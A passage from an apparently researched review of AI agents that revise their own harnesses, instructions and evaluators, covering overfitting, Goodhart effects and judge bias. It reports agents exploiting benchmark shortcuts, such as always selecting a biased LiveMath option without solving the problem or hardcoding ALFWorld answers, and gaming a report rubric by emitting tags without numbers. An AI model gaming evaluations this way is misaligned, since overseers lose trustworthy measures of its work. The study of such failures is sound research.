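Selecting by score therefore helped here, even though it causes selection bias. The choice can be better than always taking the latest version even if the winner's development score is inaccurate. The held-out games measure the actual gain. However, Lehmann and Vahdati devised this selection rule after seeing the held-out results, so it still needs a test on new lineages. The harnesses it selected were also more expensive, at $9.15 per game compared with $7.57 for the second revisions.

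Other experiments that Lehmann and Vahdati cite had mixed results. In SEAGym, by Zheng and colleagues, one schedule completed 39 of 40 harness updates while success on test tasks fell by 14.5 percentage points. In RRSI, by Xia and colleagues, gains carried over to new tasks after 20 to 40 rounds. RRSI limits how much an edit may change, and its acceptance rule takes noise and cost into account. This fits the idea that a loop should replace the current version only with good reason. But the two studies were not designed as a comparison, so the acceptance rule may not explain the difference in results.

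Agents sometimes keep the original when they have to choose one version. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simple starting harness and asked them to nominate one version for a final test. Some nominated the starting harness unchanged. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the model's task at each stage was to revise, which may be one reason it always did.

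### Validation scores that the agent can see

Ursekar and colleagues ran agents 111 times on four kinds of task, including answering questions about office documents and working in a computer terminal. They split their cases much as Ng recommends. The agents could read each development case and its result, but received only a total score on the validation cases. A separate server held the test cases and ran them after the agent had nominated a version.

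In most runs, the nominated version scored lower on the test than the best validation score the agent had seen. Selection bias alone could produce a sizeable drop. The terminal task had 36 validation cases, and each agent could run the full set four times. If an agent tested four equally good versions with 40% accuracy and independent errors, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. Ursekar and colleagues don't attribute the whole difference to overfitting, because the test cases may also have been harder than the validation cases.

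The agents in *VERSE* received more. Every round, they learned their validation accuracy, which validation tasks the latest edit had fixed or broken, and how often their code had caused errors. They never saw what the tasks were. Wang and colleagues used the description-length argument to limit how far this feedback could inflate the scores. With a chosen probability of at least 1 − δ, every validation score is within

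√((ln F + ln(2R(T + 1)/δ)) / (2m))

of its expected value. Here m is the number of validation tasks, T the number of rounds, R the number of scores for each version, and F the number of different feedback histories that the agent could receive. The length of the harness doesn't appear in the formula. An agent can write thousands of lines of code, but only the feedback can tell it anything about the validation tasks.

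Wang and colleagues ran six rounds with 50 validation tasks. With two scores per version and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives these margins:

| What the agent learns after each round | Largest error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 points |
| Whether the score improved | 32 points |
| The exact score | 55 points |
| Which tasks changed | Over 100 points |

The last margin is useless, and as with the retailer's lists of failed questions, collecting more tasks wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is informative only if the feedback is small compared with the validation set. They base their results on 108 test tasks that weren't used in the revisions.

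Validation still helped them choose a version. In 15 of 18 runs, the version with the best validation score did at least as well on these test tasks as the last version. The benefit was less consistent when Ding and colleagues added a validation set to an existing method, Meta-Harness, in 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing by validation score instead of search score improved the held-out result in ten combinations and made it worse in six.

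### Shortcuts that also work on held-out tasks

Held-out tasks can give false assurance if they share a quirk with the tasks the agent has read. In LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on research mathematics, 21 of the 35 questions used for the search included the option that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proven. That option was the right answer all 21 times.

Ding and colleagues ran three revision methods on LiveMath, and all three found the shortcut. One wrote code to detect the option, another made it the default choice, and the third added an instruction to select it without solving the problem. With one small model, the revised harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that included the option, but only 22 of the 71 that did not. Its overall test accuracy was 60%, and testing it on more new questions from the same source would not have corrected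 that figure. The error comes from evaluator bias, although the agent learned to exploit that bias by reading particular cases.

Ding and colleagues looked for such shortcuts and divided each gain on the search tasks into three parts. The share due to extra computing is how much the original harness improved when given as much computing as the revised one used, for example by running it several times and taking a majority vote. The share due to overfitting is how much the revised harness's performance dropped when they disabled the shortcuts that an auditing agent and a human reviewer had found in it. The remainder is an upper limit on the general improvement, because the audit may have missed some shortcuts.

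They applied this to 25 combinations of method, model and benchmark, 21 of which had statistically significant gains. On average, overfitting explained 54% of those gains and extra computing 14%. The share explained by overfitting varied widely by benchmark. It averaged about 85% in the 13 combinations that used LiveMath or ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and about 3% in the eight that used software repair or creative writing. How much an agent overfits evidently depends heavily on whether the benchmark offers an easy shortcut.

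The ALFWorld figure also depends on what counts as a shortcut. One revised harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and solved every search task without calling the language model. Its code listed likely places for 47 kinds of object and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning. The revised harnesses also did almost perfectly on kinds of test task that were left out of the search. Ding and colleagues call this overfitting because the rules depend on the benchmark's fixed wording and would fail if that wording changed slightly. That is right if ALFWorld is meant to measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar surroundings, but the code might be good enough for a company whose tasks always used the same wording.

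An audit of the code can miss failures that held-out tasks reveal. In two of the software-repair combinations, the audit found no shortcut and no effect from extra computing, so it counted all of the gain as possible general improvement. But both revised harnesses did worse than the original on held-out tasks. This could be because the search scores were lucky, or because the edits suited the search tasks without any obvious trick.

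Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius*, look for shared quirks by changing how a benchmark presents its tasks without changing the tasks. In OfficeQA, a benchmark built from US Treasury documents, 95.2% of the lines that give a unit, such as millions of dollars, come directly before a table. A harness can learn to look there for the unit. This also works on held-out questions, but not on documents with a different layout.

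The CHASE method pits two agents against each other. One revises the harness, and the other searches for a change of format that removes as much of the revision's gain as possible. Automatic checks confirm that the change leaves the questions and answers intact. Later revisions have to keep their gain under every confirmed change. CHASE compares the revised harness with the original one in both the old and new formats, so a format that is harder for both harnesses doesn't count against the revision.

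Zhu and colleagues tested whether gains on 21 difficult software tasks would last when they changed the formatting of the problem descriptions and the order of fields in the tools' output. HarnessEvolve, an earlier method, kept 3.81 of the 8.57 points it had gained over the original harness, while CHASE kept 10.48 of its 11.43. One task is worth 4.76 points, exactly what HarnessEvolve lost, so this is weak evidence of a difference between the methods. The gap was wider on a synthetic benchmark, where CHASE reached 38.30% accuracy and HarnessEvolve 18.27% after the researchers removed the known shortcuts.

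### Which gains carry over

Some gains carry over. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the strongest agent raised accuracy on held-out questions about office documents from 34% to about 76%. The starting harness was deliberately basic, with about 130 lines of code and a limit of 24 turns. Of the 20 main runs on this task, 17 changed the turn limit and 19 changed how the program moves from step to step. These settings affect every question, much like the learning rates in the short recipes that Bertran and colleagues studied.

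The size of these gains reflects the starting point as much as the agents. Ursekar and colleagues also tested five existing harnesses that nobody had tuned for the tasks. The best of them reached 73% on the office questions. On a second task, the best revised harness beat the best existing one by about 2 points, but on the other two tasks the best existing one did better. These comparisons slightly favor the revised harnesses, since each uses the best result from ten combinations of model and coding tool. The agents mostly brought their harnesses up to the level of good existing ones, which is useful but leaves open how far they can go beyond that level.

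Wang and colleagues ran a stricter test. Their agents revised a harness on Python software tasks, and the researchers then tested it on newer tasks in five languages, most of them not in Python. Meta-Harness gained 5.2 points on the Python tasks but only 1.2 on the new ones. An agent that had tools for checking drafts and could revise its own methods gained 8.3 points on the Python tasks and 10.3 on the new ones, so a shortcut specific to Python is unlikely to explain its improvement.

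It is, however, the result of a single revision run. Wang and colleagues evaluated each finished harness three times, which measures noise in the test but not variation between revision runs. Lehmann and Vahdati's data suggest that this variation can be large. Their three lineages with GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort used the same development games and went through the same broad kinds of revision, but one gained 33 points on the held-out games, and the other two lost 11 and 15.

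### The order of experience

The order of cases is a further source of variation for an agent that writes down a lesson after every task. Two agents can see the same cases in different orders and end up with different rules. Suppose the retailer's agent first handles a stained mattress that the company refused to take back, and notes that customers can't return used mattresses. When it later handles a clean one, it may apply the note without checking the terms. If the clean mattress had come first, the agent would have written a different note and read the next case differently.

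Giving feedback in batches avoids part of this problem. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, the model received the results of all five games together, so its harness contained no lessons from the first game when it played the second. Their design can't show how much task order matters for agents that learn from one task at a time.

To measure the effect of order, a researcher would start several copies of the agent from the same harness and give them the same tasks in different orders. Each order would need several runs, because agents differ even when given the same order. The effect of order is the variation between orders beyond the variation among runs of the same order. If one agent gained 33 points and another, given a different order, lost 15, that gap alone wouldn't show that order mattered, because Lehmann and Vahdati found a spread that wide without changing the games or the way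 the model received their results.

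## When the evaluator itself is wrong

Suppose the retailer's judge tends to accept any answer that names a delivery date, even when the reference answer says only that the courier will call. The editor notices that vague answers fail and adds a rule that the program must always name a date. Many of the dates are guesses, so the share of customers who get correct help falls by 3 percentage points. But the judge now overrates the answers by 8 points more than before, so the score rises by 5. The score would also rise by 5 on two million fresh questions, so larger or better-protected test sets can't prevent this error.

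### Goodhart's law as a change in bias

With unlimited fresh cases, sampling error disappears, and the difference between two versions' scores has only two parts:

change in score = change in true quality + change in evaluator bias

5 = −3 + 8

A bias that affects all versions equally makes the last term zero, so it is harmless. But a judge that overrates only answers with dates does harm as soon as a revision can add dates.

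This is a form of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical regularity tends to break down once officials use it for control. Before the editor's new rule, few answers named a date, so the judge's weakness hardly affected the scores. The loop made answers that named a date common because they scored well.

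A simple model shows when this lowers quality. Suppose the possible edits vary in their effect on true quality, with standard deviation σ_q, and in their effect on the judge's bias, with standard deviation σ_b. Let ρ be the correlation between the two effects, and suppose both are normally distributed around zero. When the editor selects edits by score, each point of score gained brings an average true gain of

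(σ_q² + ρσ_qσ_b) / (σ_q² + σ_b² + 2ρσ_qσ_b)

Early on, edits might differ a lot in quality, with σ_q = 2, σ_b = 1 and no correlation (ρ = 0). A one-point gain in score then means an average gain of 0.8 points in quality. Once the editor has made the obvious improvements, σ_q might drop to 0.5, and the same gain in score means only 0.2 points of quality. If, at that stage, tricks that raise the judge's score tend to make answers worse, with ρ = −0.6, each further point of score lowers quality by about 0.08 points on average.

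Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this pattern in 2022 with reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. The reward model's score kept rising while an independent measure of quality declined. Wahi cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of systems that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. In these systems, true quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

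Wahi also argues that staying close to its starting point does not make a system safe. A small change may exploit a weakness in the evaluator, while a large one may produce a system that the evaluator scores accurately. Limiting the length of edits would not have protected the retailer, since the rule about delivery dates is one sentence long.

### A judge that preferred no knowledge base

*Streaming Knowledge Compilation* (Huerta, 2026) tested ways of keeping a knowledge base of financial news up to date. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered questions with different versions of the knowledge base, or with none. The same model then scored each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer.

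| Knowledge base | All questions | Questions about particular events |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.90 | 3.97 |
| Compiled once and never updated | 3.83 | 3.83 |
| Updated with news predicted to matter | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Updated with all news, oldest removed first | 3.70 | 3.56 |
| Updated with news known in hindsight to matter | 3.67 | 3.45 |

The event questions were about news from 2025 and 2026, which was not in the model's training data. Yet the model scored highest on them with no knowledge base and lowest with the one built in hindsight. The gap of 0.52 points is nearly three standard errors by a rough calculation, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The top two rows cover 200 questions and the others 173. Huerta concludes that the judge rewarded fluent, confident answers that were probably wrong and marked down answers full of facts it couldn't verify.

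Huerta infers from the pattern of scores that the judge was wrong, and doesn't report people checking which answers were true. The inference is plausible, but the scores don't prove it. The hindsight version contained news about companies whose share prices then moved unusually sharply, but it may not have included the fact each question asked for. The extra news may also have confused a small model and made its answers worse. And the judge had the reference answers, so it could have recognised a correct fact.

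A second experiment, on Wikipedia articles, gave the opposite result. The same judge's scores averaged 3.80 without a knowledge base and 4.74 with the hindsight version. Huerta attributes this to the model already knowing a lot about large companies but little about recent Wikipedia edits. That doesn't fully account for the difference, because the financial event questions also concerned news the model had never seen, and the knowledge base appeared to do the most harm on those questions.

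Huerta recommends comparing two knowledge bases on the same questions and adding up the differences in score. This removes differences in difficulty and any bias that affects both versions equally. But if the judge gives lower scores to answers packed with facts, the comparison will still be biased towards the version with fewer facts. In the financial test, Huerta's own system beat the hindsight version by 0.12 points per question, which Huerta attributes to the judge and not to a better choice of news.

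Huerta's system chooses news before it receives any questions, so this judge never guided its revisions. If an editor revised the knowledge base by these scores, every step up the table would count as an improvement. The editor would remove recent news first, because removing it raises the score most, and would eventually empty the knowledge base. Each deletion would also look like an improvement on fresh questions of the same kind.

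A judge like the one Huerta describes would also remove exactly the rules for which the company needs a knowledge base. Suppose the retailer shortens its return period from 60 nights to 45, but the program's underlying model learned the old figure from the company's website. A rule that repeats what the model has already learned changes the answer little and can stay. The rule with the new period makes the answer less fluent, so the judge would remove it.

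Bad reference labels can have a similar effect. Wahi mentions a case in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a system's prompt.

To check whether the judge is at fault, the retailer could take 50 questions about recent changes, generate answers with and without the knowledge base, and have staff grade them without knowing which is which. If the staff find more correct answers with the knowledge base but the judge scores those answers lower, the judge is wrong. If the staff agree with the judge, the editor should fix the knowledge base.

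### Williamson's argument about philosophical examples

Philosophers have a similar problem when they revise a theory to fit accepted verdicts on examples. Timothy Williamson's book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024) argues that some of these verdicts are false and that philosophers have been fitting theories to them. The argument runs as follows:

1. Philosophers test general theories against verdicts on imagined cases, and often treat a clear conflict as a refutation.
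2. People reach many of these verdicts through heuristics, quick rules of thumb that are reliable enough for everyday life.
3. Some heuristics give false verdicts in certain cases. Since nearly everyone uses them, wide agreement doesn't rule out a mistake.
4. A large collection of verdicts therefore almost certainly includes some false ones, even if each verdict is probably true.
5. A theory with enough adjustable parts can fit any collection of verdicts, so the false ones never stand out.

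Williamson concludes that philosophers who try to fit every verdict will build errors into their theories and may reject simple theories that are true. He argues that they should accept a looser fit so that their theories have fewer adjustable parts, as scientists do when they draw a smooth curve through noisy measurements.

Arithmetic is almost enough to establish the fourth step. If a field relies on 60 verdicts and each independently has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is about 70%. Establishing the third step requires evidence about particular heuristics.

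Williamson (2023), in *Heuristics*, a draft of the book's first chapter, describes the persistence heuristic, the rule that small changes don't matter. In his example, Mary is in London when a man whistles at her, and she takes a step towards him and slaps him. Most people would rely on this rule and say she was in London when she slapped him, although the story doesn't say so and a step can take someone out of London. The rule is nearly always right, and people couldn't manage without it, because nobody can keep rechecking everything they know.

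The same heuristic suggests that losing one hair never makes a person bald. But if that were true, someone with 100,000 hairs could lose them all, one at a time, without becoming bald. Williamson accepts that one particular hair marks the boundary, even though nobody can say which. Greco (2025), in *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, a review of the book, calls him a "paradigmatic bullet biter" for defending views like this. If there is such a boundary, the heuristic is right about 99,999 of the 100,000 hairs, which would explain why it seems beyond doubt.

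A philosopher who counts "no single hair makes the difference" as data will reject every theory with a sharp boundary, including the true one if Williamson is right. His opponents can reply that the puzzle doesn't show which assumption is false. They may prefer to give up a principle of standard logic, for instance by allowing claims to be partly true. The inconsistency proves that we must give something up, but Williamson needs his account of the heuristic to argue that we should give up the verdict about single hairs.

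### When to blame a heuristic

Blaming a heuristic could become an easy way to dismiss any awkward verdict. Williamson guards against this in his discussion of knowledge. In 1963, Edmund Gettier published cases that seem to refute the old theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In a typical case of this kind, someone looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Their belief about the time is true and justified, but most people say it isn't knowledge. For decades, philosophers added conditions to exclude such cases and others found new counterexamples, so the definitions grew longer.

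Williamson regards this history as a classic case of overfitting, but he doesn't think the verdict on Gettier's cases is false. Anyone who thinks it is false would have to name the heuristic responsible, give independent evidence that people use it, show that it produces this verdict, and explain why the word "know" still refers to justified true belief when people don't use it that way. Williamson knows of no promising attempt. He also rejects the old definition on other grounds, including how it behaves in simple formal models, so his case doesn't depend on one kind of evidence.

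These requirements are also useful outside philosophy. Huerta suggests a preference for fluent answers, which could explain the judge's scores, but relies on those same scores as evidence that the judge had this preference. Having staff grade the same answers would provide independent evidence.

Williamson's comparison with curve-fitting works better for random errors than for shared ones. When a curve passes through randomly wrong measurements, new measurements soon show that it is wrong. But if a heuristic produces both the old verdicts and the new ones, a theory that copies the heuristic will keep predicting new verdicts correctly. Williamson allows for this, noting that an overfitted curve could go on fitting if the errors were very systematic. Preferring simpler theories doesn't solve the problem either, because the heuristic "small changes don't matter" is itself very simple. Philosophers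 can detect this heuristic's errors because its verdicts, taken together, contradict other things they know. A heuristic that was wrong but consistent would be much harder to detect.

Critics have also asked whether complexity is a reliable sign of overfitting. Williamson concedes that philosophers usually can't count a theory's adjustable parts, and that extra parts are sometimes an advance. Around 1960, Saul Kripke added possible worlds to the formal models that logicians use for "necessarily" and "possibly", with great success. A reader's comment on Leiter Reports (2025), a philosophy blog, objects that adding data to a theory as further parameters is a very rough description of what linguists and philosophers of language do.

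Kit Fine has defended some of the theories Williamson criticizes. One is his truthmaker semantics, which explains a sentence's meaning through the states of affairs that make it true and those that make it false. In *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson replies that this leaves a sentence and its negation too independent of each other, so the theory can fit almost anything. Fine also defends structured propositions, which have parts much as sentences do, by distinguishing basic operations on propositions from non-basic ones, a distinction Williamson calls arbitrary. The charge of overfitting is hard to apply when, as here, the two sides disagree about which parts of a theory are free to vary.

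### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers would say that their method already allows for false verdicts. In reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named and made famous in ethics, people adjust general principles and particular judgements until the two are consistent. If a principle conflicts with a judgement, they may revise either one. Someone who finds a simple, well-supported theory of vagueness could therefore reject the verdict that no single hair makes the difference between being bald and not being bald.

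Philosophers don't have to treat every verdict as final, but being free to reject verdicts doesn't tell them which ones to reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes David Lewis's permissive view that intuitions and theories are all simply opinions, and that a philosopher's reasonable goal is to bring them into equilibrium. Suppose 30 of someone's opinions come from one faulty heuristic and three conflicting ones come from careful observation. Dropping the three would restore agreement with the fewest changes, but counting opinions is misleading because the 30 amount to a single piece of evidence.

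Williamson had earlier objected that reflective equilibrium, described only as mutual adjustment, isn't an adequate account of a philosophical method. Edward reports that he compared it with the way scientists adjust theories and observations to each other. But scientists also study how their instruments work and where they fail, which this description of reflective equilibrium leaves out. *Intuitions, Biases, and Extra-Wide Reflective Equilibrium* proposes a version of the method with a mechanism for checking how much biases influence intuitions. If such a check works, information about where a verdict came from can count against it, even when the verdict fits well with everything else.

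### Revising the evaluator too

A revision loop can also correct its evaluator. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Grades the Grader?* with agents that write and revise reusable instructions for themselves. One task, writing sections of analysts' reports, had no accurate evaluator, so the team used a rubric that, among other things, counted tags linking claims to their evidence.

The agents' revised instructions raised the rubric score by 0.26, partly because they led the program to write tags in place of the numbers those tags were meant to support. At the peak, about 30% of tags had no number beside them. A separate, stronger language model compared the new reports with those from before the revisions and, excluding ties, picked the old ones 88% of the time.

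The team added a check for missing numbers and ran the loop again. Only about 1% of tags now lacked a number, but the outside judge still preferred the old reports almost as often. Its explanations complained about the tags themselves, which the report format requires. The team therefore explained the format to the judge and had it compare the same pairs of reports again. The table gives the share of decided comparisons that the revised reports won:

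| Revised reports | Judge without format instructions | Judge with format instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 12.2% | 51.5% |
| After the repair | 12.6% | 77.0% |

The score rose from 12.2% in the first result to 77.0% in the last, but the judge changed along with the reports, so the 64.8-point rise can't show how much the reports improved. The repair added 0.4 points when scored by the original judge and 25.5 points when scored by the new one. The change of judge accounts for the rest of the rise, which is 64.4 points in the first case and 39.3 in the second.

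The same problem arises whenever an evaluator and a version change together. If E₁ and E₂ are the old and new evaluators, and v₁ and v₂ the old and new versions, then

E₂(v₂) − E₁(v₁) = [E₂(v₂) − E₂(v₁)] + [E₂(v₁) − E₁(v₁)]

The first bracket is the improvement as measured by the new evaluator, and the second is the effect of changing the evaluator. To separate them, the retailer has to keep its old versions and rescore them with the new evaluator. This still doesn't show that the new evaluator is better, because one that passed every answer would produce excellent scores.

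In the report task, the team had a good reason to prefer the second judge, because the tags were part of the required format. However, they rewrote its instructions after reading its criticisms of these same reports. The 77% was therefore measured on the pairs used to revise the judge, and a new set of reports graded by people would be better evidence.

### What an outside anchor has to do

An anchor is a set of cases whose correct verdicts come from a source other than the evaluator being revised. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also built evaluators automatically, by combining small checks for particular faults. They selected combinations partly by how well they agreed with an anchor of ten cases, five good and five bad. Another language model labelled the outputs in these cases by comparing them with reference answers. When the team turned off the safeguards tying selection to the anchor, all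 three runs on the report task ended with an evaluator that passed 94% to 100% of the outputs it judged.

The agents' results on the tasks did not reveal this failure. Agents trained with the useless evaluators did as well as those trained with the anchored ones, apparently because practice helped even without proper grading. In a database task, agents improved as much with an evaluator that agreed with the true results only 50% of the time as they did with the true results themselves. A company that saw the agents improve and then used such an evaluator to approve their work would be approving it almost at random.

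Ten cases are also very few for choosing between evaluators. An evaluator that is right 80% of the time has an 11% chance of getting all ten right. If a program tries 30 such evaluators with independent errors, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets all ten right. The team reduced this risk by also requiring agreement with other checks on unlabelled outputs, and by measuring the result on a separate test set. But the agents' instructions could be rolled back according to results on that test set, so it was not a true holdout for the instructions.

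An anchor should include outputs from the revised versions, because revision can produce errors that nobody anticipated. In *VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote a program to check each of 30 file-management tasks. These programs agreed with an independent, human-written checker on all 141 cases constructed in advance, but on 113 of the 122 different results that agents later produced.

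In Li and colleagues' system, agents revised their way of working during each search, but the generated checking programs changed only between searches, so scores within a search were comparable. With the weaker of two models, the number of tasks accepted by an independent checker rose from 6 to 18 out of 30. The generated programs also accepted three wrong results. The system repaired all three programs by comparing these results with correct ones from the stronger model. However, the independent checker had identified the three errors, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a system without one would need another way to find them.

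Each repaired program also had to give the same verdict as before on every earlier constructed case. This stops a repair from undoing earlier ones, but it would also preserve any wrong verdicts. In a set of database tasks, the generated programs disagreed with the independent checker on 5 of 120 constructed cases. An anchor set like this therefore needs its own procedure for correcting verdicts, based on evidence from outside the loop.

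For the retailer, the anchor could be 100 answers that experienced staff grade against the company's current terms, drawn from several recent versions and including some that the judge scored unusually high. If the judge's grades match the staff's on 90 of them, the true rate of agreement on such answers is probably between about 84% and 96%. The staff should also compare the judge's mistakes across versions. Ten mistakes spread evenly over the versions matter much less to the choice between them than ten mistakes that all favor the newest version, such as marking its answers correct when they contain invented delivery dates.

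## The reason for a change and the score that kept it

A judge that grades every answer accurately can still lead the retailer's editor to keep a false rule, because the judge is given only the program's answers and not the rules behind them. An entry in a knowledge base can have two kinds of support: evidence that it is true, such as a clause in the company's terms, and the test result that led the editor to keep it.

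The loop was right to keep the mattress rule, because the terms allowed such returns and adding the rule raised the score. It also makes the right decision when a rule has no good reason behind it and lowers the score. Suppose the editor misreads a courier's email and writes that the company delivers on Sundays. Some answers go wrong, the score falls, and the editor undoes the edit.

The loop goes wrong when the reason for a change conflicts with its effect on the score. A rule with no good reason behind it can raise the score by luck or by making up for a mistake elsewhere. A true rule from an excellent source can lower the score if the reference answer is out of date or if another rule depended on the mistake it corrects. Good reasons don't guarantee good results either. In Lehmann and Vahdati's experiment, evidence supported at least part of every revision, yet held-out scores fell in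 12 of the 27 lineages.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose the prices on the retailer's website include 20% tax, but the first version of the knowledge base has a rule that they exclude it. Whoever wrote the rule was looking at a wholesale price list, which excludes tax. The program therefore adds tax a second time and quotes £720 for a £600 sofa. Of the 200 test questions, 40 ask for the total cost of an order, and the program gets all 40 wrong.

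The editor reads the failures and notices that in each one the reference answer is five-sixths of the program's answer. The editor concludes that the company takes one-sixth off every order, and adds a discount rule. No such discount exists, but 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, so every total is now right. If the program already answers the other 160 questions correctly, its score is perfect.

Later, someone in finance points out that website prices include tax. The editor corrects the tax rule, and the program takes one-sixth off the correct price. The score drops to 160, so the editor undoes the correction.

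| Tax rule | Discount rule | Quoted price of a £600 sofa | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | £600 | 200 |
| Corrected | False | £500 | 160 |
| False | Removed | £720 | 160 |
| Corrected | Removed | £600 | 200 |

Changing either rule alone lowers the score by 40 questions. Changing both leaves the knowledge base with no false rules, but the score stays at 200. An editor who keeps only edits that raise the score would undo this one too. PACE would never accept it, because the old and new versions don't differ on any question.

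More questions about totals wouldn't reveal the problem. Even an itemised bill shows the right tax, since £600 less one-sixth is £500, and 20% tax on that is £100. The errors appear only when a customer asks whether website prices include tax, or how to claim the discount. They would also stop cancelling out if the tax rate changed. If it rose to 25% and the company updated both its website prices and the rate in the rule, the program would multiply each price by 1.25 × 5/6 and quote totals about 4% too high.

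The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). Physicists can't test a hypothesis by itself, because deriving a prediction from it requires other assumptions, including some about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each piece.

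The retailer's score also applies to the whole set of rules, so a perfect score supports the tax and discount rules only in combination. When correcting the tax rule lowers the score, greedy acceptance rejects the correction as if it were the error, although the tax rule is now true and the discount rule is wrong.

A loop that changes one entry at a time can't escape from such a pair, and trying every pair takes many runs, since 300 rules form 44,850 pairs. But the retailer has an advantage over Duhem's physicist, because finance staff can check each rule against the company's pricing policy without running the program. The loop gets stuck because it goes by one total even when that total conflicts with the policy check.

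### Bundled edits and lost sources

Editors often make several changes before running the test. Suppose ten changes together raise the score by six questions. A correct rule on returns gained eight, a false rule about Sunday delivery lost two, and the other changes made no difference. The editor keeps all ten, with the same justification logged for each.

In *Holding a Steady Course*, Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues (2026) raise this problem for AI agents that store skills from earlier tasks. An agent can succeed at a task despite taking some harmful steps, so the overall outcome doesn't show which steps are worth keeping. Their system, KEEL, breaks each skill into separate claims and links them to the specific checks that the agent's work passed or failed. Later tasks can then confirm or contradict one claim without affecting the rest. KEEL hides contradicted claims from the agent but keeps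 their history.

On 166 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 44.0% of the time with no stored knowledge, 53.6% with the benchmark's own method of storing skills, and 65.7% with KEEL. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with KEEL (28.9%) than with no stored knowledge (37.3%). Fan and colleagues suggest that weaker models may struggle to interpret the extra material. They tested KEEL without its skills and without its lessons from failures, but not without the claim-by-claim tracking, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the tracking.

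The retailer's editor could split the bundle by removing each change in turn and running the test ten times. This would expose the Sunday rule if the scores weren't too noisy. But testing every change separately would also bring back the problem with the tax and discount rules, which the editor has to change together. It seems better to allow bundles where the changes depend on each other, and to record a separate reason for each change.

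Summaries lose information in a different way. The wholesale list supported the claim that wholesale prices exclude tax, but someone shortened this to "prices exclude tax". Once the summary has replaced the original note, a later editor can't tell, even by rereading it carefully, that it was about wholesale prices.

*EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents EvoMem, a memory system that records the old text, the new text, the reason and the evidence each time an agent changes a memory. The agent normally uses the latest memory, but can look up the history when a question depends on an earlier state. Average accuracy on the paper's tests of changing software and user preferences rose by only 1.5%. Success on chains of related tasks, where one failure fails the whole chain, rose by 3.7%.

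### One report counted many times

A driver reports that the Leeds depot is closed on Sundays. An assistant copies the report into a log, a language model summarises the log, and an editor pastes the summary into the knowledge base. Someone who checks the claim will find four records that agree, all based on one person's observation of the depot.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, work out how much belief such reports deserve. Suppose a source has been right c times and wrong w times, and nothing else is known about its reliability. If both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely at the start, one observation by this source gives odds of

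(c + 1) / (w + 1)

in favour of what it reported. If the driver has been right seven times and wrong once, the odds are 8 to 2, or a probability of 80%. What a further report adds depends on where it came from:

| Further report | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the driver's report | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| A new observation by the same driver | 12 to 1 | 92% |
| A new observation by another driver with the same record | 16 to 1 | 94% |

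A new observation from the same driver adds less than one from another driver because any doubt about the first driver's reliability applies to both observations. Someone who treated all four records as independent would multiply four 4s together and get odds of 256 to 1, or a probability of 99.6%.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether language models can learn to ignore the copies. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, on invented cases. Each prompt gave the sources' past records and linked every copied report to the report it came from. Ordinary training taught the models the correct probabilities for a range of examples. The researchers' method, LQET, added penalties when a copy changed the model's answer, when new evidence had a different effect after a series of copies, or when the order of the reports affected the answer.

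They then gave each model eight more copies, each quoting the model's own previous answer. With ordinary training, the log-odds of the answer moved by an average of 1.01 for Qwen and 1.11 for Phi, although they should not have moved. A shift of 1.01 turns a probability of 50% into 73%. With LQET, the average shifts were 0.09 for Qwen and 0.12 for Phi.

A model could also do this by ignoring every new report. To rule that out, the team compared pairs of cases in which the same person reported the same result, once as a copy and once as a new measurement. After ordinary training, the difference in the models' answers was about 3% (Qwen) and 7% (Phi) of what it should have been. With LQET it was 78% and 77%. In the main test, errors in response to new evidence also fell by 41% and 44%, so the models had not just become less responsive to reports.

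LQET used 13 versions of each training case and ordinary training used seven, so some of the improvement may come from the extra examples. More seriously for the retailer, every prompt included correct links between the reports. The summary about the Leeds depot has probably lost its link to the driver, and the study doesn't test whether a model could recognise it as a copy without that link. LQET also did better in another experiment, in which a more confident model received more copies of its own claims, but the people passing on the claims were simulated.

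### What should a reviser keep?

Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed about whether a reasoner needs to keep the reasons for its beliefs. The dominant theory of belief revision, AGM, doesn't require it to. The theory is named after the initials of Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985.

AGM represents someone's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that includes everything that follows logically from them. Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and its consequences. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and as little else as possible. Revision adds p while keeping the beliefs consistent, by first removing the negation of p:

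K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

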